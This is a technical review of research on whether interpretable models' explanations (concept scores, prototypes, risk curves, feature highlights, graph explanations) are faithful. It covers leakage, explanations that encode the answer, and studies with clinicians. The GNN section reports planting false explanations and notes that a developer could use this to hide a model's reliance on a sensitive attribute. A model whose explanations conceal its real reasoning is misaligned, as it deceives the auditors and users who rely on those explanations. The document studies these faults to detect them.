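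The swapped-attribute test doesn't depend on a heat map, and it leads to the same conclusion. All six models reported the removed attributes more often (39% to 50% of the time) than the new ones (28% to 34%), including the CEM, which had a concept accuracy of 96% on ordinary photographs. The CEM that Bader and colleagues tested was right about only 81% of ordinary concepts but did much better on the swapped ones. The two studies trained their models differently, so this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that models gain some of the last points of concept accuracy by memorising species.

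PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given their true values reaches about 12% accuracy. The three hard models reached 9 to 10%, while the three soft ones reached 71 to 75%, so most of the soft models' accuracy must come from something other than the concepts' true values. Anyone who saw only a concept accuracy of 98% and a task accuracy of 75% would probably conclude that the concepts explained the answers.

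The benchmark also combines three of its measures into an "intervention risk", meant to indicate how unsafe it is to correct a model's concepts:

risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

Soft models tended to be more accurate but riskier by this formula. *CBM-Bench* describes the formula as a heuristic with equal weights. For the ordinary CBM on the bird data, switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM alone would lower the risk score by 0.37. A direct correction test is better evidence when the labels it needs are available.

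### When a vision-language model supplies the concepts

Label-free CBMs make these problems harder to detect because they replace expert labels with scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP. If CLIP gives a high score for "spiculated margin" because the whole image resembles pictures of cancer, the CBM learns to do the same. Its concept predictions can then match their training targets perfectly without anyone having checked whether either refers to the margin.

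The vision-language models also have grounding problems. Bader and colleagues tested whether six of them could pick the right attribute for each swapped bird from a list. The best model was correct in 46.8% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for random guessing. The six models picked the removed attribute in 18 to 27% of cases, at least twice the rate expected by chance. Training on huge collections of images therefore helps, but the models' answers still tend to reflect what a species usually looks like.

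Tapli and colleagues, who reached high accuracy with random strings as concepts, propose checking a concept set before training. For each image, they convert the vision-language model's scores into shares that add up to 1 and compute their entropy. With four concepts, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.36 bits, while four equal shares have 2 bits. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, as expected when the names suit the images. This check can help researchers reject an irrelevant list, but it can't show that a relevant name is attached to the right evidence, because a model that scores "blue crown" far above the other concepts for every blue jay would also have low entropy. They also recommend routinely comparing a model's accuracy when it uses relevant concepts with its accuracy when it uses irrelevant ones, to test whether the names matter at all.

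Some newer models find their concepts in the data and name them afterwards. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. One pattern may respond to several unrelated things, so that no single name fits. *CBM-Bench* compared two measures of this problem in five such models. Both use the 15 images that activate a concept most strongly. The first has a vision-language model describe the highlighted regions and measures how much the descriptions vary. The second checks whether the regions fall into visually separate groups. Two models that ranked among the worst on the first measure were the best on the second. Human judgements correlated with both measures, somewhat more strongly with the second. All five models had low semantic coherence.

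### Concepts that don't fit together

Even well-grounded concepts can mislead if the list omits another concept that changes how they relate. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one to grow as the other shrinks. But diving into the ocean reduces both distances, which the traveller can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

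Their definition compares two known concepts, r and l, with a pattern j that a sparse autoencoder has found in the same network. Each is a direction in the network's internal feature space, and each pair has a similarity between −1 and 1. The three are frustrated if

sign of similarity(r, l) ≠ sign of [similarity(r, j) × similarity(l, j)]

In news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both increase with intensity. The left side is negative and the right side is positive, so intensity frustrates the pair. The strength of the conflict is the size of the product on the right, which is 0.40 if the similarities to j are 0.8 and 0.5. A pair's score is its largest such conflict over all the patterns. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the answers of a separately trained black box, especially when its output is uncertain. Without this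 weighting, the score could not reliably distinguish a simulated round Earth from a flat one.

A missing concept can also limit accuracy. For a simplified statistical model, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

best accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(A/B)

The outcome depends on whether an underlying score is above zero. A is the variance in that score that the known concepts can predict, and B is the remaining variance. Suppose one known and one hidden concept each raise the score by 1 per unit, and B is 1. If the two concepts are unrelated, A is 1 and the best possible accuracy from the known concept alone is 75%. If the hidden concept tends to rise by 0.5 for each unit of the known one, their effects add up, so A is 1.5² and the best accuracy is 81%. If it tends to fall by 0.5, their effects partly cancel, so A is 0.5² and the best accuracy is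 65%.

In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate when hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones than when they reinforced them. When the concepts conflicted, the models also predicted the known concepts less well and distorted the relationships between them. The accuracy of black-box models did not differ significantly between the two cases, so the conflict had not simply made the task harder.

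The evidence from real data is weaker. Parisini and colleagues used two tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and telling gulls from terns in the bird photographs. For each, they trained one CBM with two concepts and another with a third, frustrating concept added. Adding it reduced the frustration score of the original pair, with p = 0.049 in both tasks. These results only just pass the usual threshold, and they come from ten overlapping splits of each dataset. The researchers also chose the missing concept in advance, so the results don't yet show that the score can alert a hospital to a clinical finding nobody has thought of, which would be its most valuable use.

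### "This looks like that"

Prototype networks avoid the need for concept names by explaining a prediction with pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and compared its reasoning to the way ornithologists and physicians explain difficult images. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how it works:

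1. A neural network turns the image into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers.
2. Each prototype is also a list of numbers, which the network learns during training. To show it to a user, the system finds the training image with the most similar patch and displays that patch.
3. For a new image, the network computes the squared distance between each prototype and every patch. A smaller distance means greater similarity.
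4. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each class.

The user sees two pictures, perhaps the throats of the new bird and of a sparrow from the training set, along with a similarity score. The score compares the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent the pictures. Suppose the network represents a bird's eye as (0.9, 0.1), a car headlight as (0.8, 0.2) and another bird's eye in shadow as (0.3, 0.7). The squared distance from the first eye is 0.02 to the headlight and 0.72 to the other eye, so the headlight gets a much higher similarity score. Training favours distances that help to separate the classes, but nothing in the training objective forces them to agree with human judgement.

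In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) describe a semantic gap between similarity in the network's feature space and similarity in the image. They found that ordinary JPEG compression artefacts could be enough to mislead ProtoPNet's comparisons. This matters in hospitals because two sites may compress the same kind of scan differently.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, give the most vivid demonstration. They took ProtoViT, a recent prototype network that recognises 200 bird species, and deliberately replaced its bird prototypes with parts of car photographs. They also made a version with prototypes from bird species that the model doesn't have to recognise. The table shows the accuracy in naming the bird for three underlying networks:

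| Underlying network | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best car version reached 85.7%, only 1.5 points below the same network with its own prototypes. Its explanations have the usual form, but they compare birds to cars. One version identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a headlight (similarity 3.23 out of 4). Other matches paired black wings with black car doors, or blue feathers with blue paint.

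The experiment shows that a prototype network's high accuracy is no evidence that the pictures it displays are meaningful, although such networks don't normally pick cars. Some of the matches may really have colour in common, but the user can't tell from a picture of a headlight whether the network responded to its colour, its shape or something no person would notice. A picture of another bird's eye is just as ambiguous, but it would look like a reasonable explanation to most people, so the version with other bird species is more troubling in practice. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to see the resemblance they expect.

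### Risk curves from the same patients

An additive model has no such hidden feature space. Each curve shows exactly what the model adds to its prediction for that input, but it can still mislead anyone who reads it as a fact about patients. Suppose two blood measurements always rise together, and the risk score rises by 2 points for each unit they rise. One model could add both points for the first measurement, another could add both for the second, and a third could add 5 for the first and subtract 3 for the second, which would make the second look protective. All three would make identical predictions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) gives a less extreme example, in which swapping one input for a related one raised the typical error only from 0.528 to 0.539 but produced a different explanation. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are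 GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares fitting methods on the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. One method takes the inputs in turn, while a variant always picks the most informative input and so tends to leave weaker, correlated inputs with nearly flat curves. The two were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.834 and 0.833. Assumptions about smoothness also change the curves. Two methods produced curves with a sudden drop in the risk of death at a blood-oxygen ratio of 332, while a third, with an AUC of 0.828, produced a smooth one. The drop was real in the data but had no biological meaning. It appeared because patients without a measurement, who were mostly healthier, had been assigned the average value, 332.

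Later work reduces the ambiguity without removing it. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) adds a training penalty when the contributions of different inputs are correlated. Zhang and colleagues object that if two inputs are identical, the penalised model will use only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. The penalty also covers only straight-line correlation, so two curves can avoid it and still depend on each other. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive confidence intervals for each curve of a popular additive model without refitting it many times, as is usually required. These help separate a real bend from noise, but an interval around one method's curve doesn't include the different curves that other methods would produce. Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one. A doctor who saw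 the second blood measurement look harmful in one model and protective in another would know not to base treatment on either curve.

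## Can a highlighted part of the input give away the answer instead of explaining it?

Feature selectors seem to avoid the ambiguity of concept names, prototypes and risk curves, because they explain a prediction by highlighting the part of the input it came from. Such a model consists of two networks. The selector reads the whole input and keeps a few features, such as some of the pixels in an X-ray. The predictor receives those features, with the rest masked, and computes the answer. Designers often train the two jointly by minimising

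total loss = prediction loss + λ × number of features kept

where λ sets how strongly training favours short explanations. Since the predictor never receives the masked features, it is tempting to conclude that the visible ones must explain the answer. But the selector has read everything, and its choice of features can carry information that the features themselves don't contain.

### A blank pixel that names the digit

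Suppose a model has to recognise handwritten digits, and ten pixels along the top edge are black in every image. The selector identifies the digit, then keeps only the first of those pixels for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. The predictor receives only that pixel and outputs the digit that matches its position.

This model's explanation is a single pixel, and the model is as accurate as its selector. The pixel is always black, so its value carries no information about the digit. All 3.3 bits needed to tell ten equally common digits apart come from the pixel's position, which the selector chooses. The selector therefore classifies the digit, but the explanation doesn't show how it does so.

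Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the selector and predictor together rewards selections that give away the answer. If the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, the loss is lowest when the selector keeps at most one feature per input. A more informative explanation with several pixels would increase the loss without improving the prediction. Their proof extends to uncertain answers, because different combinations of kept features can stand for different probabilities.

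They also proved that joint training tends to omit control-flow features, which determine what other features matter. In their example, a patient has chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to keep, then leave out the blood test. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so including the test would raise the loss without improving the prediction. The doctor then sees the image but not the blood test that determined the choice.

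Both cases resemble concept leakage in a jointly trained CBM. Two networks trained together can develop a private code to pass information between them. In a CBM, the code can be the difference between concept scores of 0.1 and 0.4, while here it is the choice of which parts of the input to keep.

### Training on random masks

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate predictor that never trains on the selector's choices. Its training keeps or masks each feature at random, with equal probability, so the pattern of masked features carries no information about the answer. EVAL-X therefore has to learn to predict the answer from the visible values. Given the black pixel from the example, it should assign equal probability to all ten digits. Retraining an evaluator on the selector's output wouldn't work, because the evaluator could learn the same code.

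Jethani and colleagues applied EVAL-X to two popular joint models, L2X and INVASE, on handwritten digits. They also tested their own remedy, REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks and trains the selector to find features that this predictor can use.

| Model | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all pixels | 97.8% | – |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
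| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X recognised 96% of digits from one pixel, but EVAL-X did little better than chance with the same pixel. On chest X-rays, L2X distinguished enlarged from normal hearts with 75.0% accuracy, which fell to 54.0% under EVAL-X. On artificial data with a control-flow feature, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, depending on the dataset.

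The drop in accuracy under EVAL-X can reflect more than hidden information. EVAL-X is trained on masks that keep each of the 784 pixels with 50% probability, so nearly all of them keep between 350 and 434 pixels, and its training includes almost no very short explanations. This may account for some of INVASE's drop. Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's highlights best on 50 chest X-rays, which is evidence that the highlights are plausible but can't show whether they encode the answer.

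### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general test for such codes. An explanation encodes the answer if

P(answer | values shown, selector chose these features) ≠ P(answer | values shown)

for some explanations that the selector actually produces. For the black pixel, the right side is 10% for each digit and the left side is 100% for one of them.

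Their example of a control-flow feature uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the answer equals a in 90% of cases. If c is 0, it equals b in 90% of cases. The selector keeps a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Suppose a user sees only that a is 1. Across all cases with a = 1, the answer is 1 only 70% of the time, because a is irrelevant in half of them. But when the selector has chosen a, the figure is 90%, because the selector chooses a only when c is 1, and the user never sees c.

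Some established tests don't detect this. ROAR and FRESH check whether the features left out of an explanation can still predict the answer. Here they can't, because the selector has removed the only coin that mattered from them, so both tests give the explanation a perfect score.

EVAL-X does better. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. In the coin example, that explanation shows c together with the relevant coin. But if explanations may contain only one feature, an encoding explanation can outscore one that doesn't encode. Measured by average log-likelihood, where higher is better, the encoding selector scores −0.44, while a selector that always shows feature a, and encodes nothing, scores −0.61.

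REAL-X has the same weakness because it trains its selector towards a similar goal. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it omitted the control-flow feature for at least 80% of simulated inputs. In an image test where a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, it omitted the patch for every image. In the earlier experiments, REAL-X could keep as many features as it needed. Separate training therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, much as Mahinpei and colleagues found for concept scores.

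Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × (information the choice adds about the answer, given the values shown)

In the coin example, the choice adds 0.10 nats of information. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, which lowers the encoding selector's score from −0.44 to about −2.5, well below the −0.61 for always showing a. They prove that a large enough α ranks any explanation without encoding above any explanation with it, but the α required depends on which two explanations are compared. Estimating the added information also requires trained models, and a large α magnifies their errors. An explanation without encoding can still be useless, such as one that always highlights the same irrelevant pixel.

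STRIPE-X can also test explanations from models without a separate selector. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some reviews used one adjective for a day and another for a film, then ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

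Post-hoc highlights can mislead in a related way if the method looks for evidence in favour of one answer. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a discharge note that reads "denies chest pain". If the highlights leave out "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital might appear to have an 80% chance.

### Can a selector be free of leakage?

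Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, distinguish two kinds of hidden information. Label leakage is information about the answer, as in the definition of encoding. Feature leakage is information about the values of masked features. Their example has two independent yes-or-no features, and the answer is their sum:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the predictor receives | Answer |
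|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Feature 1 is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Feature 2 is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Feature 2 is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

One of two terms isn't enough to work out their sum, but the predictor receives a different input in each case, so it can recover both features and always answer correctly.

They prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it keeps. An auditor can therefore test a selector by changing only the masked features and running it again. The selector leaks if it now makes a different selection, or the same one with a different probability. In the digit example, replacing a 3 with a 7 leaves the black pixel unchanged but moves the highlight. One such case proves leakage, but a limited search that finds none can't rule it out.

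Their own method, SUWR, satisfies the condition by revealing features in rounds. Each choice depends only on values already revealed, and the model can't take a choice back. For the chest-pain patient, it could reveal troponin first and then choose an image, and the explanation would include both. Blank areas can be evidence in this design. SUWR recognised a picture of a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one above it. The empty patch was informative because the model had chosen where to look before seeing what was there.

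To avoid leakage, the selector's first choice can't depend on the patient. A selector that may keep only one feature therefore can't adapt to the patient without leaking, provided that every combination of feature values can occur. Suppose it keeps the heart scan for some patients and the chest X-ray for others. Without leakage, it would have to decide whether to keep the scan from the scan alone, and whether to keep the X-ray from the X-ray alone. If a patient's scan and X-ray both met the conditions for being kept, the selector would have to keep both, but it may keep only one. This explains why REAL-X failed when limited to one feature.

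Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a task with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each explanation length. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth model, TabNet, all exceeded that limit, which proves that they leaked. SUWR stayed within it. This proof requires knowing every input and answer, so a hospital couldn't repeat it with patient records. SUWR's guarantee also covers only which features reached the predictor, so a user may still not understand how the predictor used them.

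Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to joint training but change what masking does. Most selectors replace a masked feature with a fixed value such as zero, which a predictor can learn to read as a signal. If the selector blanks out the temperature on every warm day, for example, a blank comes to mean "warm". Hide&Seek instead gives the predictor

m × true value + (1 − m) × random value

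for each feature, where m lies between 0 and 1 and is the importance shown to the user. The random value comes from the range that the feature normally takes, so it should look like real data.

Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is impossible if the random values also fit the features the selector kept. Such values are hard to generate, so in practice they draw each feature separately. When features are correlated, this can produce unlikely combinations, such as a child's height with an adult's weight, which a predictor could learn to recognise as artificial. In their experiments, they found no leakage, even with highly correlated features.

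Even with perfect replacements, the selector can still leak the answer through its choice of which features to keep. Suppose feature 1 is a fair coin that determines the answer, and feature 2 is an unrelated fair coin. The selector keeps feature 2 whenever it equals the answer, and otherwise keeps nothing. Half the time, the predictor receives the original feature 2, which matches the answer. The rest of the time it receives a random value, which matches the answer half the time. The predictor can therefore get 75% of answers right by copying an irrelevant feature. Training may well produce a selector that keeps feature 1 instead, but random replacement doesn't rule out this kind of leak. The test of changing masked features would detect it, because the decision to keep feature 2 depends on feature 1.

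### Self-explaining graph networks

The same two-part design is common for graphs, such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor selects part of the graph and a classifier predicts from that part. A chemist who asks why a molecule might cause mutations would see a few highlighted atoms.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that, under idealised conditions, training favours trivial explanations in several common GNN designs. A trivial explanation is the smallest part of the graph that would get the same prediction on its own.

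A model might classify a triangle of three connected nodes by either of two rules. The answer is "yes" under the first rule if the graph has at least one edge, and under the second if every node has an edge. The triangle gets a "yes" under both rules, and so does a single edge with its two end nodes. The trivial explanation is therefore one edge in either case, and the user can't tell which rule the model follows. The difference matters because adding an unconnected fourth node would change the answer under the second rule but not the first.

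A prime implicant, a stricter kind of explanation, distinguishes the two rules. It requires the prediction to stay the same whichever parts of the original graph one adds back. A single edge is still enough for the at-least-one-edge rule, but not for the every-node rule, because adding the third node without its edges turns "yes" into "no". The every-node rule needs two edges, which together reach all three nodes.

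Trivial explanations meet the stricter standard when a positive answer depends only on whether some pattern is present, such as a particular group of atoms. Many chemistry tasks are of this kind. When the rule is about every node, the highlighted part can be too small to identify the rule. Azzolin and colleagues propose adding a simple, readable predictor for information that doesn't depend on how the nodes are connected, leaving the graph network to explain the patterns.

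### Explanations unrelated to the decision

Their analysis assumed that the classifier would label any piece of a graph correctly, which rules out a private code between the extractor and the classifier. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its main example, the answer is "yes" if a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the answer. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then highlights violet for "yes" and green for "no", so the classifier only has to recognise the highlighted colour.

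As with the blank pixel, the highlight gives away the answer without explaining it. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach their lowest possible training loss this way. Swapping green and violet would work equally well, so the same highlight could mean "yes" in one model and "no" in another.

They then showed that someone could plant such explanations deliberately. They trained three designs on four datasets to highlight irrelevant nodes chosen in advance. One design, GSAT, highlighted almost exactly the chosen atoms in molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Its accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 80.6% after normal training. A developer could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute.

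Because these explanations were known to be false, they could also be used to check the standard measures of faithfulness. Most of these measures depend on whether editing the graph changes the prediction. If an explanation is sufficient, changing the rest of the graph should not affect the prediction. The table gives the percentage of false explanations that each measure rejected, as a range across the three designs. Higher percentages are better.

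| Test (name in the literature) | Coloured nodes | Digit images | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything else (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Remove random edges elsewhere (RFid−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap the rest with another graph's (Suf) | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

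The swap test detected nearly every false explanation for molecules but almost none for the coloured nodes, so its success on one kind of data is weak evidence that it will work on another. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

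EST is the new test from Azzolin, Teso and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Keep the highlighted part of the graph.
2. Add back different portions of the rest, to make many graphs between the highlighted part and the full graph.
3. Run the whole model, including the extractor, on each one.
4. Reject the explanation if any prediction differs from the original.

Suppose a model answers "yes" only when a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Given a graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, it answers "no" and so highlights the green node. Removing edges doesn't change the answer, because only the colours count. Removing everything except the green node doesn't change it either, because the model treats a tie of zero red and zero blue nodes as "no". Neither test finds a problem. But EST might try a version that keeps the green node and has one red and two blue nodes.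 The answer then changes to "yes", which shows that the green node wasn't sufficient for "no".

With 50 attempts per graph, EST still missed about half of the false explanations for coloured nodes. More attempts raised its rejection rate to about 65%. It can also reject good explanations, because removing atoms may create something unlike any molecule in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. EST can't detect padding either, since a normally trained GSAT highlighted everything in the sentences and EST rejected none of its explanations.

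False explanations also appeared when Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained the same designs normally, without trying to plant them, using settings that favoured short explanations. One design, SMGNN, recognised 86.8% of the digits in a set of images but highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On molecules, GSAT and SMGNN tended to highlight single atoms that carried little information about the answer instead of meaningful chemical groups. On the digit images, however, GSAT highlighted the digit itself, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations, so the design alone doesn't determine whether the highlights are meaningful.

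A check that needs less computing is to run a model on its own explanation and see whether it highlights the same parts again. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the edges whose scores change are mostly unimportant. They attribute this to graph networks computing an edge's score partly from its surroundings, which the first explanation has altered. Their correction lowers the scores of unstable edges. At a typical setting, an edge that scores 0.9 and then 0.5 might drop to 0.54, while one that scores 0.8 both times stays at 0.8. The correction improved explanations in their experiments and adds only 4% to 6% to the computing time.

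But a private code can be perfectly consistent. If the extractor from the coloured-node example receives only the green node it highlighted, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes and highlights the green node again.

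## Would users or regulators notice a model that only looks transparent?

Testing a model by changing masked features or editing a graph requires access to the model and time to experiment. A clinician usually has only the screen. In the OR example, the screen shows concept 1 as "absent" whether the score behind it is 0.1 or 0.4. The clinician can notice a problem only if she edits the concept and the answer changes in a way that seems odd to her.

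No published study seems to have tested whether users can detect leakage. Researchers have mostly studied whether a visible explanation helps people notice that the model's answer is wrong, which is an easier problem. The results are mixed and give little reason to expect that people would be good at detecting leakage.

### Early experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models all behaved identically, but they displayed either few or many input features, and participants saw either how the model worked or a black box. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Participants who could see inside the model were also worse at spotting and correcting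 its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These models really were transparent, so even a faithful explanation can distract people from an error.

*HIVE* (2021) asked nearly 1,000 participants to use explanations from several methods, including prototype networks, to tell a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. The explanations led people to trust incorrect predictions too, and did not help them enough to tell the two apart. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid the activation values that prototype networks use. The second objection is more serious, since people might do better if they could see those values.

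In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when heat maps accompanied them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps were post-hoc explanations, so the result may not apply to models with built-in concepts or prototypes.

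### People who could change the concepts

The largest experiments on concept bottleneck models are recent. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, recruited 705 members of the public for two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received one of four kinds of support:

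| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts did not significantly raise people's overall accuracy in either study, compared with seeing the answer alone. But when the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts without being able to change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. On the sparrows, participants who changed at least one concept during the study reached 86%, significantly higher than those who saw only the answer. The participants who changed concepts may simply have been more motivated, as Bogani and colleagues acknowledge, although the same comparison showed no such benefit on the emails.

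People in the studies also left most visible mistakes uncorrected. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Participants changed 22% of the wrong concepts in the emails and 33% of those in the sparrow pictures. (They also changed 9% and 5% of the right ones.) Even the 33% came from a favourable case, because the researchers had chosen photographs in which all six features were clearly visible and had checked the labels by hand. Some participants may have noticed a mistake and overruled the model's answer without correcting the concept, but a safeguard that depends on users correcting concepts would still have failed in those cases.

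None of these participants could have discovered leakage. Bogani and colleagues trained the two parts of each model independently and used yes-or-no concepts, so the models had no leakage as Parisini and colleagues define it. The screen showed a blue box for each concept the model had detected and a grey box for each one it had not. A leaky model with soft scores could have used the same display.

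### Dermatologists

The closest study with medical experts is much smaller. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues asked 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each. The clinicians could use a concept model's diagnosis as a second opinion and change the score of each concept with a slider. The model was right on 70% of these images.

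Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes in 32 of the 120 cases. Clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time when they changed nothing, but with its original diagnosis only 66% of the time when they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using the sliders brings clinicians' trust closer to the model's accuracy, and that those who don't use them trust the model too much.

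A simpler explanation is that clinicians used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. Agreeing with a model 70% of the time is also useful only if the model is right in those cases. Clinicians who used the sliders were right in 78.6% of cases and the others in 78.0%, so if they judged the model better, it hardly showed in their diagnoses. With 12 people, the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

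Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concepts more accurate without making the diagnoses more accurate. A leaky model could produce this pattern, but so could a model that weights the concepts differently than a dermatologist would. Furby and colleagues favour the second explanation and did not measure leakage. A clinician who moved a slider and saw the diagnosis stay the same could not tell which explanation was correct.

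The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a similar model. This time people agreed with the model more often when they changed a concept (87% of those games, compared with 77% of the rest), but their play did not improve significantly. So exploring a model can lower people's trust in one setting and raise it in another, and it did not clearly improve their decisions in either.

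### Sonographers and prototypes

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a prototype network on nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. Each participant estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images without help, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of training images.

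The model's estimates reduced participants' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without them. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

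Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which means following the model when its estimate is better than one's own and ignoring it when it is worse. This hardly changed, from 65.8% without explanations to 69.2% with them, but participants became slightly more confident. If an explanation raises confidence without improving judgement, a false explanation might do the same, though the study didn't test any. The evidence is limited because the study had only ten participants, who all went through the stages in the same order and had no training in estimating age by eye.

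*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of studies with clinicians, includes a similar result. In one of the stronger studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a post-hoc heat map raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

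### What a test of leakage would need

These experiments measure whether people reach the right answer or rely on the model at the right times. A model that only looks transparent can give the right answer while showing the wrong reason, and the user would see nothing wrong with the patient's diagnosis. Most people would still object if a digit recogniser offered one black pixel as its explanation, but a tumour grade shown next to a treatment recommendation is much harder to question because it is the kind of reason a doctor would expect.

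Even studies that ask people to judge a model by its concepts usually ask whether its answer is correct. *Clarity* (2026) showed participants up to 70 concepts, coloured green if they supported the model's answer and red if they opposed it. In one example, for a scene with 13 true concepts, one model displayed 20 concepts, 10 of them right, and another displayed 54, 11 of them right. A person might well distrust the longer list because so many of its concepts are wrong, but noticing wrong concepts is different from noticing leakage.

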